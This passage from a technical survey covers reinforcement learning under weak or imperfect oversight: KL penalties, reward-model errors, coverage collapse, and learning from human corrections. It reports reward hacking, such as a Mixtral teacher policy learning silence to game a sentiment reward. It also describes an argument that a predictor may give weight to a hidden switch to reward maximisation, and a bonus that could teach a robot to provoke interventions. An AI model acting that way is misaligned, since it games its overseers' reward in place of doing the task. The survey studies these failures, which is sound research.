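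Suppose a person never takes a certain action, but a predictor that hasn't seen enough of the person's behaviour gives it a probability of 1%. The KL divergence from the person to the predictor is only 0.01, so the predictor counts as a good imitation. A trained policy that matches the predictor also takes the action 1% of the time. Its divergence from the predictor is zero, but its divergence from the person is infinite, because the person never takes that action.

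The problem is worst in new situations, where a careful predictor has to keep an open mind. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and gives shorter explanations more weight. Their argument resembles the one Armstrong and Mindermann used for planners and rewards:

1. Take any explanation of how the person behaves.
2. Add an instruction to start maximising reward when some event happens for the first time.
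3. Until that event, the two explanations make the same predictions, so no amount of past data favours one over the other.
4. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the altered explanation keeps about a millionth of the original's weight.

The predictor therefore gives the switch a probability of at least about one in a million. A trained policy that makes the switch has a KL divergence from the predictor of at most about 14, however long it maximises reward afterwards. More data about the person hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. The ideal predictor is impossible to build, so the theorem doesn't describe current models, but it is a warning about what better predictors might do.

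An experiment with the language model Mixtral showed part of the effect. The trained policy played a teacher in a written conversation, while the original Mixtral played the student and was also the base policy. A small sentiment model scored the positivity of the student's replies from 0 to 1, and this score was the reward. The team set a strict limit of 10 or 20 on the KL divergence over the whole conversation.

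The policies, which played the teacher, learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student usually is too, and the sentiment model gives an empty reply a neutral 0.5. Starting the silence used up most of the allowed divergence, but continuing it added almost none, because a good predictor assigns a high probability to a pattern continuing. A policy that always does what the base policy does in one of 22,000 conversations has a KL divergence of 10 from it. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence.

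Another language model preferred the original Mixtral's teaching to the trained policy's in 85% of comparisons when the limit was 10 and 89% when it was 20. Heavy tails can't explain this failure, since the reward never exceeds 1. The experiment doesn't test the whole theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to maximising reward.

Longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence had at least as large a share of empty replies as shorter ones, even though their average divergence per token was smaller. A policy's behaviour can therefore change completely while its average divergence per token stays low, and Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers track the total instead.

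Cohen and colleagues also propose a more cautious base policy. It uses several plausible explanations of the person's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three explanations put an action at 20%, 5% and 0%, it gets 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true explanation is among those used, any policy within a given KL divergence of this base policy is also within that divergence of the person. The system should need help less and less often. Cohen and colleagues couldn't test the proposal because they had no practical way to compute such a base policy for a language model.

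## When training starts from a weak policy

A base policy is weak if it rarely produces the behaviour that training should find. Safeguards that keep the trained policy close to such a base policy guarantee little. A χ² penalty can ensure that training won't lower the true reward, but if the base policy solves 5% of its problems, this only guarantees that the trained policy will solve at least 5%. To do much better, the trained policy has to move away from the base policy. The learned reward may then be inaccurate for behaviour better than any it was tested on. Good behaviour may also be too rare for training to find, or training may converge on mediocre behaviour.

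### A reward tested on poor answers

Suppose 1% of a base policy's answers are good. Among 10,000 random pairs of its answers, only about one pair contains two good ones. A learned reward that misranked every such pair would lose only 0.01 percentage points of measured accuracy. But if training succeeds, the policy soon produces mostly good answers, and further training then depends mainly on how well the reward ranks good answers against each other.

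*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that training quality depends on how accurate the learned reward is among high-quality answers, rather than on its average error. An experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) shows how a reward can guide early training well and later training badly. The researchers trained policies against two language models that reasoned before judging answers, only one of which had been trained as a judge. The policy that learned from the trained judge reached a gold-standard rating of 803 but had dropped to 501 by step 460, when the policy that learned from the other model was at 542.

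A frozen reward doesn't always fail in this way. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), researchers adjusted a reward using answers from four other models, then used it unchanged to train Qwen3-1.7B. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. But the run was short, and the researchers could check the reward only because they had an answer key.

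### Coverage

A policy that learns by trial and error can only reinforce what it tries. *Coverage* is how much probability it already gives to the good behaviour that training should find. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure it by averaging this quantity over prompts:

1 / (probability of a best answer)

This is the expected number of tries needed to get a best answer, so a larger number means worse coverage. A few hard prompts can dominate the average. If the policy gives a best answer 50% of the time on one prompt and 0.1% of the time on another, the average probability is about 25%, but the average number of tries is (2 + 1,000) / 2 = 501.

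Training is also wasted when successes are rare, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score. If 1% of answers are correct, a group of eight contains at least one correct answer only about 8% of the time. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, 57% of the groups were either all correct or all wrong.

A cleverer search can reduce the number of judgements needed, but it can't avoid the cost of generating answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate these two costs. Some existing algorithms need a number of judgements that doesn't depend on coverage. But unless an algorithm has a large share of all possible answers judged, it must in the worst case generate at least about

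min(C, exp(R / λ))

answers. Here C is the largest factor by which the target policy raises the probability of any answer, R is the range of the reward, and λ is the strength of the KL penalty. The proof hides one good answer among a huge number of others. The learner can search blindly through the model's possible settings, which takes exponentially long, or keep sampling from the base policy until the answer turns up.

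The second term is there because the KL penalty limits how much more often the target policy can give an answer than the base policy does. With R = 1 and λ = 0.1, the limit is a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so an answer that the base policy gives once in a billion tries would still appear at most about once in 45,000. The penalty therefore shortens the search partly because the policy no longer has to learn to give the rarest good answers often.

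Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that limits both the number of judgements and the amount of computation needed when coverage is good. It generates many pairs of answers from the base policy but requests a judgement only if a pair differs enough from those already judged. The number of judgements therefore stays bounded however many answers it generates, which is useful when people do the judging. Under further assumptions, searching step by step takes even less computation. Suppose an answer needs 20 correct steps and the base policy gets each one right half the time. A complete answer is then correct about once in a million tries, but each step takes only two tries on average if the learner can tell which steps are good. These results are for simplified models in which training adjusts only the last layer.

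Existing reward models, even imperfect ones, can also help a weak policy get started. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy with a nearly optimal KL-penalised reward must also cover the optimal policy. Coverage is measured by dividing the optimal policy's probability of giving an answer by the other policy's probability of giving it, then averaging this ratio over the optimal policy's answers. A value of 1 is perfect. With R = 1, λ = 1 and a shortfall of 0.1 in penalised reward, the value is at most 1.9. Lowering λ to 0.1 raises this limit to about 485 million, which guarantees almost no coverage.

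The algorithm collects some of its human comparisons using policies trained on existing reward models, and favours the policies that seem to perform best. If one of the reward models is good, this reduces losses early in training. Later the algorithm can rely on a policy learned from the human comparisons, so errors in the existing reward models need not have a lasting effect.

### Fresh and fixed feedback

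Coverage can also improve during training. In Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, the comparison is between collecting all the feedback on the base policy's answers and collecting a new batch after each update. They study direct preference optimisation. Let C measure how poorly the base policy covers the target, R how far apart the two policies' parameters may be, and ε the error allowed in those parameters. Leaving out constants and some slowly growing factors, the number of comparisons needed in the worst case is

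fixed data: C / ε²

fresh data: the larger of C × log(R / ε) and R² / ε²

With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, this is 1,000,000 comparisons for fixed data and about 39,000 for fresh data. Both methods need a first batch of about C comparisons, because that batch has to come from the base policy. With fresh data, later batches come from better policies and contain more useful comparisons.

The team also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a reward model to choose the better of each pair of answers. Before this training, the model won 32.0% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for answer length. Training raised this to 41.3% with three passes over fixed data and to 45.4% with three rounds of fresh data.

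People didn't label the new answers in this experiment. The theory also assumes that the feedback follows the true preferences. Kim and colleagues note that otherwise the policy will converge to the labeller's preferences. They prove a similar result for policies that learn directly from a reward model's scores, though the reward model's own error remains.

### The pull of mediocre answers

Even a policy that sometimes gives the best answer may learn to give a mediocre one instead. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient, the family of algorithms that includes GRPO. These algorithms adjust a policy in small steps that increase its average reward. In the simplest case, the policy keeps a separate number for each output, and a higher number makes that output more likely. Training changes the number at the rate

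pull = probability × advantage

where the advantage is the output's reward minus the policy's current average reward. Suppose a policy gives bad, mediocre and best outputs with probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. Their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the average is 0.205.

| Output | Probability | Advantage | Pull | Pull if the mediocre output scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.60 | −0.205 | −0.123 | −0.006 |
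| Mediocre | 0.39 | 0.295 | 0.115 | −0.004 |
| Best | 0.01 | 0.795 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

The best output has the largest advantage, but the policy produces the mediocre one 39 times as often, so training reinforces the mediocre output about 14 times as strongly. Because probabilities add up to 1, the best output can become rarer even though training reinforces it. Under these equations, the mediocre output reaches 99% and the best falls to about 0.3% before the best begins to recover. Recovery is slow because the best output is by then so rare that its reinforcement is only about 0.002.

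Scoring the mediocre output 0 instead lowers the average reward to 0.01, so only the best output has a positive advantage and training reinforces it from the start. The altered reward is less accurate, but training with it reaches the best output sooner.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long. Let p be the best output's initial probability. As p shrinks, the time needed to get close to the best reward grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13) with correct rewards, but no faster than 1/p if the mediocre output wrongly gets the lowest reward. The guaranteed ratio between these times grows very slowly. Ignoring constants, it is only about 3 when p is one in a million, although the real ratio may be larger.

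The theorem doesn't cover the example above, which only illustrates the mechanism. For it to apply with the same rewards, the bad outputs would have to start at no more than 5% and the best output below about 8 in a million. The analysis also simplifies training, mainly by assuming a single prompt, exact gradients instead of estimates from samples, and a policy much simpler than a neural network.

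This theorem also assumes that the outputs have nothing in common, so reinforcing one doesn't directly affect another's number. If reinforcing the mediocre output directly lowers the best one's number, the delay is longer and may be permanent. If the mediocre and best outputs are very similar, the policy may need the reward for the mediocre one to reach the best one. For example, a program that handles most cases may share nearly all its code with one that handles every case.

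### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues use this analysis to classify errors by their effect on training.

| Error in the reward | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful | The policy can learn to produce the bad output |
| A bad output that is more common than the best one gets a middling score | Harmful | Training can stall on the bad output |
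| An output's wrong score is below the policy's initial average | Usually benign, unless it is the best output | Training generally doesn't reinforce it |
| An output that the base policy almost never produces gets a wrong score | Benign | Its pull is tiny |
| A mediocre output that is more common than the best one gets a low score | Can be beneficial | Training moves past it |

The same error can affect policies differently. A reward of 0.5 for a bad output can trap a policy whose average reward is 0.2, but a policy with an average of 0.6 would learn to avoid that output. Errors on rare outputs are also safe only for a limited time. The theorem guarantees that such an error does little harm only if the output is exponentially rarer the longer training lasts.

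The usual accuracy test for reward models treats every wrongly ranked pair of answers as equally bad. Shang and colleagues propose a version that ignores a wrong ranking if the rejected answers all score below the policy's average. To test it, they trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and used another reward model as the true reward.

The new measure was usually better at predicting which reward models would produce the largest improvements, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to answers that the policy rarely produces didn't consistently help, although the theory suggests it should. Accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set predicted the results much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. Developers therefore still lack a reliable way to pick a reward model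 without training a policy on it.

### Partial credit

The same problem can arise when designers reward partly correct answers. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to write answers that followed two instructions at once, one of which might be to start with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the answer followed, and the other gave 1 only if it followed both.

When one of the two instructions was much easier for the base policy, it could end up learning only that one with partial credit, but could learn both with an all-or-nothing reward. When the two instructions were about equally easy at the start, both types of reward tended to work well.

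Partial credit can still work better when fully correct answers almost never appear, because an all-or-nothing reward then gives the policy almost nothing to learn from. Shang and colleagues cite a study in which starting with partial credit and switching to all-or-nothing rewards later worked better than using all-or-nothing rewards throughout. However, initial probabilities alone don't determine the outcome. In some of their own tests, the policy quickly learned both instructions with partial credit even though one started out much harder.

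### Losing good answers during training

A policy that starts with good coverage can lose it during training. Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a case in which the policy initially needs at most six tries on average to produce a best answer. When they train it with REINFORCE, the basic algorithm from which GRPO descends, the average reward rises steadily, but best answers become so rare that finding one would take roughly exp(1/√ε) tries, where ε is the final shortfall in reward that the designer will accept. Cutting ε to a quarter roughly squares this number. They call the effect *coverage collapse*. The calculation uses exact gradients, so bad luck in sampling can't explain the effect.

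A KL penalty towards the base policy doesn't prevent the collapse, because the penalty has to be weak for the policy to come within ε of the best reward. With λ = 0.01, an answer that has become a thousand times rarer gets a bonus of only 0.01 × log 1,000 ≈ 0.07.

They propose strengthening the penalty and, at the start of each round, replacing the base policy in it with the latest policy. Solving a round exactly would multiply each output's probability by exp(reward / λ), then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The best output has the largest multiplier, so it always becomes more likely. With λ = 1, the best output's probability in the three-output example rises from 1% to 2.1% in the first round and reaches 58% after eight.

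Real training solves each round only approximately. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that if the approximation is close enough, the shortfall after T rounds is at most λ × log(2C) / T, where C is the base policy's expected number of tries. On most prompts, the policy also keeps giving best answers at least half as often as the base policy did. The theorem assumes that training uses the true reward.

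### When exploration reaches beyond the reward

When the reward is learned, resets weaken the penalty's protection against errors in the reward. Eight exact rounds with λ = 1 produce the same policy as a single round with λ = 1/8. More rounds would weaken the penalty further, until the policy gave only the highest-scoring answers.

The two teams reach opposite conclusions about one algorithm of this kind, REBEL. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that a version of it preserves coverage and approaches the highest reward. Kim and colleagues call it flawed because the policy eventually concentrates on the highest-scoring answers. That concentration is good only if the scores are right. The differences in their chatbot experiment were small. REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that partly restored the penalty towards the base policy was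 still improving in the fifth round, at 44.1%.

Methods that favour rare successes face the same difficulty. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more weight to reward levels the policy seldom reaches, which helped the policy avoid mediocre solutions in tasks such as maze navigation and code optimisation. In the three-output example, its formula would reinforce the best output about five times as strongly as the mediocre one. But if the rare output were worthless and scored 1 by mistake, the formula would reinforce it just as strongly. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) warns of the same risk when a system selects among the base policy's answers.

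A weak policy can improve through exploration if the overseer can judge the new behaviour. Each round of training then makes good answers more common, and the next round of feedback can separate the better ones from the rest. This feedback can come from an exact checker, or from people who can recognise a better answer even if they couldn't have written it. If a frozen reward model does the scoring, exploration also produces answers unlike those it was trained on. New human labels can correct the resulting scoring errors, but only when people can see them, which they couldn't when the robot hand only appeared to grasp the object.

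## Learning from the corrections of a weak teacher

The teacher whose actions or corrections guide a learner can be weak too. The learner can copy the teacher's actions, choose the actions from which the teacher would go on to earn the highest return, or treat each intervention by the teacher as a sign of trouble. Copying keeps the learner near the teacher's level. The other two methods can take it further only if the teacher's returns or the timing of the interventions contain information that the teacher's actions lack.

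### Copying the teacher's actions

A perfect copy earns exactly what the teacher earns, so

regret of the copy = regret of the teacher + loss from imperfect copying

More demonstrations shrink the second term but not the first. The second term can be slightly negative, because a copy that always takes the teacher's most common action leaves out the teacher's random slips, though it still repeats the teacher's consistent mistakes. Leaving out random slips also matters when training strong language models on weak labels.

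Imperfect copying can also lead to large losses. Suppose a task lasts 100 steps and the learner has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each one. If it has only seen the teacher's own runs, it may not know how to recover, and could lose a point at every remaining step. The average loss would then be about 0.001 × 100² / 2 = 5 points. An algorithm called DAgger avoids this by letting the learner act and asking the teacher what they would have done in the states it reaches. If the learner then loses only one point per mistake before recovering, the average loss falls to 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 points.

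DAgger still treats the teacher's action as the right answer. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong et al., 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment, when it should learn not to get so close.

### Choosing by the teacher's values

A learner can look for the action that would turn out best if the teacher took over immediately afterwards, instead of trying to predict what the teacher would do. If Q(s, a) is the teacher's value for action a in state s, and V(s) is the teacher's value for the state itself, then the action's advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s).

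The *performance difference lemma* shows that these advantages add up to the whole difference between the two policies:

learner's return − teacher's return = Σ γ^t × average of [Q(s, learner's action) − V(s)]

The sum is over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, ..., γ is the discount factor, and each average is over the states the learner reaches at step t. Researchers usually cite *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) for the lemma, though *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits work by Howard from 1960.

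One can prove the lemma by letting the learner act for the first few steps and the teacher finish the task. As the learner's share grows from no steps to all of them, the return goes from the teacher's to the learner's. Each added step changes the return by the average advantage of the learner's action at that step, because the teacher still plays the rest. Adding up these changes gives the lemma.

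Suppose the learner always picks the action with the highest Q. V is the average of Q over the actions the teacher might take, so the highest Q can't be lower than V. Every term in the sum is therefore zero or positive, so the learner does at least as well as the teacher, however weak the teacher is.

The coin-flipping thermostat, with its return of 1.13, shows how much a learner can improve on a teacher that acts at random. At 66°F, switching the heater on is worth 2.06 by the teacher's values, so the learner switches it on, for an advantage of 0.93. At 68°F it switches the heater on again, for a discounted advantage of 0.65. At 70°F both actions are equally good, so the advantage is 0. These advantages add up to 1.58, which brings the learner's return to 2.71, the highest possible.

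Real learners have to estimate these values and will sometimes pick the wrong action. *Data-driven Planning via Imitation Learning* (2017) shows that the learner still beats the teacher if the learner's errors lose less value than the teacher loses by not always taking the action with the highest teacher value. A learner with several teachers can also use the highest of their values in each state as a baseline. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (2020) extends the lemma to such baselines, and *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) proves that a policy that improves on this baseline does at least as well as the best single teacher.

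### What the teacher's values hide

The guarantee compares the learner with the teacher, not with the best possible policy. Suppose an agent must first go left or right. From there, the teacher would earn 5 on the left and 2 on the right. A learner that uses the teacher's values therefore goes left, even though the best play on the right earns 10.

More data won't change this, because the values already accurately predict what the teacher would earn, but the learner needs to know what it could earn itself. Suppose going right leads only to a choice between two buttons, worth 10 and 2, and the teacher always presses the one worth 2. If the learner ever got there, it could use the teacher's values to choose the better button. But at the first step, the value of going right is only 2, because that is what the teacher would earn, so the learner never goes right.

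One solution is to treat the improved policy as the new teacher and repeat the process. The improved policy presses the correct button, so going right is now worth 10. However, this requires accurate values in states the learner doesn't visit. A learner that always goes left gathers no experience on the right, which is a coverage problem.

### Mixing the teacher's and the learner's continuations

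Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, propose an algorithm called LOLS that judges actions partly by what the learner would do next. They designed it for tasks such as parsing, where a program works through a sentence and decides how its words fit together. For each training sentence, LOLS does the following:

1. The learner makes its own decisions up to some point in the sentence.
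2. LOLS tries every possible action at that point.
3. After each action, the teacher finishes the sentence with probability β, and otherwise the learner does.
4. LOLS compares the finished parses with the correct one and trains the learner to prefer the actions that led to the fewest errors.

A policy is *locally optimal* if changing any single decision would not improve it. Over T decisions, LOLS guarantees that

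β × (learner's loss − teacher's loss) + (1 − β) × (gains still available from single changes) ≤ T × δ

The second bracket adds up, over all T steps, how much the learner could still gain by changing its decision at that step alone. The learner's average error in picking the best action is δ, which may stay above zero even with unlimited data. Suppose β = ½ and T × δ = 1. If the learner only matches the teacher, these gains total at most 2, so it is nearly locally optimal. If it beats the teacher by 10, the gains could total as much as 12, but it has already improved a great deal.

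A locally optimal learner can still fail the left–right example. If it goes left and would press the wrong button on the right, it has to change both decisions to do better. With β = ½, going right looks better than 5 only if the learner can already earn more than 8 there, perhaps because it has learned from similar states elsewhere. Chang and colleagues also prove that reaching a local optimum by changing one decision at a time can take on the order of 2^T updates for T decisions, or about a billion when T = 30.

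Their experiments were more encouraging. They trained parsers on articles from the *Wall Street Journal* with three teachers. One was optimal, one made the right choice when it was obvious and an arbitrary choice otherwise, and one always chose arbitrarily. The table gives the percentage of words that the trained parser attached to the correct parent word.

| Teacher | Teacher finishes | Either finishes (LOLS, β = ½) | Learner finishes |
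|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Right when obvious | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Arbitrary | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

Mixing the continuations made the quality of the teacher much less important. The mixture beat the learner's own continuations even when the teacher's choices were arbitrary, though by only 1.9 points and with no error margin given. Mixing can also lower accuracy when the teacher is optimal. In a second task, labelling words by part of speech, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 94.1%.

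Chang and colleagues scored every finished parse against a correct answer, so their results are about learning from a weak teacher when the final score is always accurate. Most people training a robot don't have such a reliable score.

### Interventions as a sign of trouble

RLIF works without a task reward. A person watches a robot and takes over when it seems to be doing badly. The action just before the takeover gets a reward of −1, every other action gets 0, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the robot to avoid the penalties. The method relies on the idea that noticing a mistake is easier than correcting it well.

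Luo, Dong and colleagues separate the teacher, whose actions replace the robot's, from the judge, whose values determine when to intervene. The same person can judge actions well even if they perform them clumsily. In simulations, the person took over when the judge rated the teacher's action clearly above the robot's, with a small chance, typically 5%, of intervening when they shouldn't or failing to intervene when they should.

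They also prove a limit on the learner's regret:

learner's regret ≤ min(teacher's regret, judge's regret) + δ × ε / (1 − γ)

Here the judge's regret is the regret of the policy that the judge's values are based on. δ is how much worse an action must be before the person steps in, and ε is how often the learner's actions differ from the teacher's or from the judge's, whichever happens more often. The corresponding limit for DAgger includes the teacher's regret but not the judge's. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.1, ε = 0.5, a teacher's regret of 2 and a judge's regret of 1.5, the limit is 2.0 for RLIF and 2.5 for DAgger.

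The theorem is of little use for very weak teachers, because it assumes that the teacher's own actions would not be bad enough to interrupt. In the proof, this means that each of those actions is within δ of the judge's choice. By the performance difference lemma, the teacher's return is then at most δ / (1 − γ) below the judge's, or 1 point in this example.

In the experiments, however, RLIF's advantage was largest with very weak teachers. The table gives results for two simulated legged robots and a simulated robot hand that turns a pen. A score of 100 is roughly expert performance. HG-DAgger is a version of DAgger in which the teacher takes over at will and the learner copies the teacher's actions.

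| Task | Teacher | RLIF | RLIF with random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walker | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Two-legged walker | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopper | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

The score depended heavily on the quality of the judge. With the walker's weakest teacher, it fell from 103 to 67 when the judge's values came from medium-quality data, and to 34 when they came from poor data. With a strong teacher, copying could still score higher. HG-DAgger scored 113 with the best walker teacher when the teacher took over at random for 85% of the steps.

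The simulated rule for interventions doesn't fully explain these gains. It compares the robot's action with the teacher's, so a robot that copied a bad teacher would avoid interventions too. Every method also started with 10 to 50 expert runs, which may have steered RLIF towards better behavior. Copying only those runs scored 44 on the walker.

Luo, Dong and colleagues also tried RLIF on a real robot arm with a human operator. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and succeeded in all 20 test trials after about 20 minutes. It learned to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate.

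### Adding an imperfect reward

Designers can often write a rough reward, or proxy, even when they can't write the true one. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) combines a proxy with occasional corrections. Labellers look at short clips of the agent's behaviour, pick a moment where it went wrong and name a better action. They corrected at most 1% of the agent's steps.

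The agent first learns from the corrections through a *margin loss*:

highest of [Q(s, a) + C for every other action, and Q(s, corrected action)] − Q(s, corrected action)

Suppose the margin C is 1 and the agent assigns a value of 3 to the corrected action and 2.5 to the best alternative. The loss is 3.5 − 3 = 0.5, and it falls to zero once the corrected action's value exceeds the alternative's by 1. The agent then trains on the proxy reward while keeping the margin loss, which spreads the effect of each correction to earlier states. It also uses its own recent choices as labels in states that nobody has corrected, which keeps training stable.

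The team tested the method on Atari video games with simulated labellers. These are the scores with the larger of two budgets for corrections.

| Game | Labeller | Proxy only | Corrections only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 66 | 2 | 25 | 62 |
| Hero | 26,866 | 19,414 | 13,259 | 23,344 |
| Seaquest | 1,072 | 707 | 790 | 1,275 |

Combining the two signals usually worked better than using either one alone, but the agent outscored its labeller in only one of the seven harder games, Seaquest. The method also worked with careless labellers. Performance held up when fewer than a quarter of the corrections were random, and with half of them random the agent could still do much better than the labeller.

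In a small test with real people, 500 corrections were enough for the agent to win at Pong by about 8 points on average, while an agent that only copied the corrections lost by 11. In a driving simulation, agents trained with the combined method crashed in 22% of episodes, and agents that only copied corrections crashed in 41%.

Jiang and colleagues argue that the signals help each other because they usually go wrong in different situations. They don't prove when this holds, and their Atari experiments test it only weakly. The simulated labellers had trained on the same simplified score that served as the proxy, so there was no reason for their goals to differ. The proxy and the labeller can't correct errors that they share.

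### How people really intervene

Most of these experiments used simulated teachers. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people as they supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, and compared their behaviour with the usual assumptions. They measured the quality of an action by training a strong reference policy and calculating

(steps to the goal after this action) / (steps to the goal after the best action)

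The best action scores 1, and an action that doubles the remaining time scores 2. Demonstrations of whole tasks averaged 1.91, while interventions averaged 3.16. In 30% of interventions, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took control. People may find it harder to steer well from the awkward positions in which they take over.

In the states where people had intervened, the fully trained robot's choice also tended to have a higher reference value than the person's. The people weren't necessarily wrong, since they and the robot both succeeded about 70–80% of the time. The team thinks they were often using different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A learner that copies such corrections may mix two good strategies and perform badly.

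The timing of interventions didn't fit RLIF's assumption either. The robot's actions looked about as good just before a takeover as at other times, but its recent progress was worse. A rule based on whether the robot's expected success had fallen over the last nine steps predicted 61% of interventions in new data, compared with 45% for a rule like RLIF's. The nine-step rule is still crude, since only 18% of the interventions it predicted happened.

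RLIF penalizes the last action before a person takes over. If the person takes over after performance has declined for a while, the real mistake may lie several steps earlier. Reinforcement learning can carry the penalty back to that mistake, but it needs more experience to do so. When four people supervised two simulated tasks, RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 and 12,000 steps allowed.

Q-OIL does almost the reverse of RLIF. It rewards the robot for succeeding at the task and adds a small bonus for actions that people take during an intervention. The bonus encourages the robot to explore what people tried without forcing it to copy them, and its influence fades as people intervene less often.

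A bonus of this kind can teach the robot to make mistakes that trigger an intervention. Suppose the bonus is 1 point, the discount factor is 0.9, and a certain mistake always makes the person take over at the next step. An ordinary value function would credit the mistake with 0.9 points. Q-OIL therefore keeps two value functions. One includes the bonus and guides the choice of action. The other leaves it out and supplies all estimates of future reward, so the bonus never affects the values of steps before the intervention.

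The team tested Q-OIL on two-armed robots that already had a trained control model. The comparison method, which is Q-OIL with the bonus set to zero, combined reinforcement learning with copying the corrections. Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 attempts, while the comparison method never succeeded. Q-OIL also poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 70% of 10 attempts, compared with 30% for the other method. With Q-OIL, people controlled the robot for 18% of the training steps on the first task and 11% on the second, compared with 25% and 24% with the other method.

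Better teachers still helped. In simulations, copying was competitive with Q-OIL when the corrections were perfect, and Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest teachers. Teegavarapu and colleagues acknowledge that their sample of eight people in a simulator is small.

### Human values as a floor

In the left–right example, the teacher's values did harm because the learner treated them as final. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses them only as a lower limit. The robot first learns from successful human runs how much return to expect if it acts as people do. A penalty then applies whenever its own estimate for the human-like action falls below that figure. If the human figure is 0.6, the penalty pushes an estimate of 0.4 up but leaves an estimate of 0.8 unchanged, so the robot can learn that the action earns a higher return than people achieved.

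The method also ranks the actions the robot took shortly before an intervention below the human-like action. A second component, the *action fence*, marks out the actions people tend to take in each situation. Inside the fence, the robot picks whatever action it values most, without a penalty for differing from people. Any action outside the fence ranks below the human-like one. The floor would let a learner discover that going right is worth 10, but the fence would prevent this if people had always gone left.

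The team tested the method on a real robot arm, with 20 demonstrations per task and human corrections during training. HIL-SERL, one of the comparison methods, adds human corrections to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm's training data. The table gives success rates over 60 trials without human help.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block into place | 87% | 17% | 100% |
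| Unscrewing a cap | 77% | 2% | 100% |
| Fitting a gear | 38% | 7% | 95% |
| Inserting a plug | 5% | 0% | 92% |
| Routing two cables | 5% | 0% | 95% |

ReF-HIL first reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of training, depending on the task. HIL-SERL has achieved high success rates in other work, so its results here probably reflect the short training time. The trials cover only one trained policy per method and task, so they don't measure how much the outcome varies between training runs.

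On cable routing, success fell to 47% without the guidance from human values, and it fell by 18 points without the fence. On gear assembly, removing the fence raised success from 95% to 100%, so limiting the robot to human-like actions can also reduce its success.

In another cable-routing test, copying directly lowered the robot's success rate. The team kept the fence but added a penalty for differing from the human-like action inside it. After about 70 minutes, the robot succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 90% without the penalty. A policy that only imitated the human data reached 65%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap is large.

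### Corrections as comparisons

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, learn a value function by treating each correction as a comparison between the person's new path and the robot's planned one, without assuming that the correction is the best possible. They also compare successive moments before the intervention, assuming that each was worse than the one before.

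One study used 876 corrections that 120 people gave a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. Comparing the corrected path with the planned one at 30 points best predicted where the person wanted the object to go, and worked much better than treating each correction as one comparison between whole paths. The moments before the intervention better predicted when a person would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds instead of 1.2. A model that used both sources made both predictions well, including for people whose corrections it had not seen. But it was trained on tasks where the researchers knew the goal, so it didn't have to tell people's values from their mistakes on its own.

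Assuming that a correction is better than what it replaced is weaker than assuming that it is correct, but the weaker assumption can still be wrong. In the Q-OIL study, the person's action had a higher reference value than the robot's in only 52–70% of corrections, depending on the participant. Comparing single actions is a stricter test than comparing whole paths, and some of the disagreement may come from people who had a different solution in mind. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet trained a robot on the learned values. Doing so would show whether the robot finds behaviour that scores well only because some comparisons were wrong.

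## Can a learner become better than its overseer?

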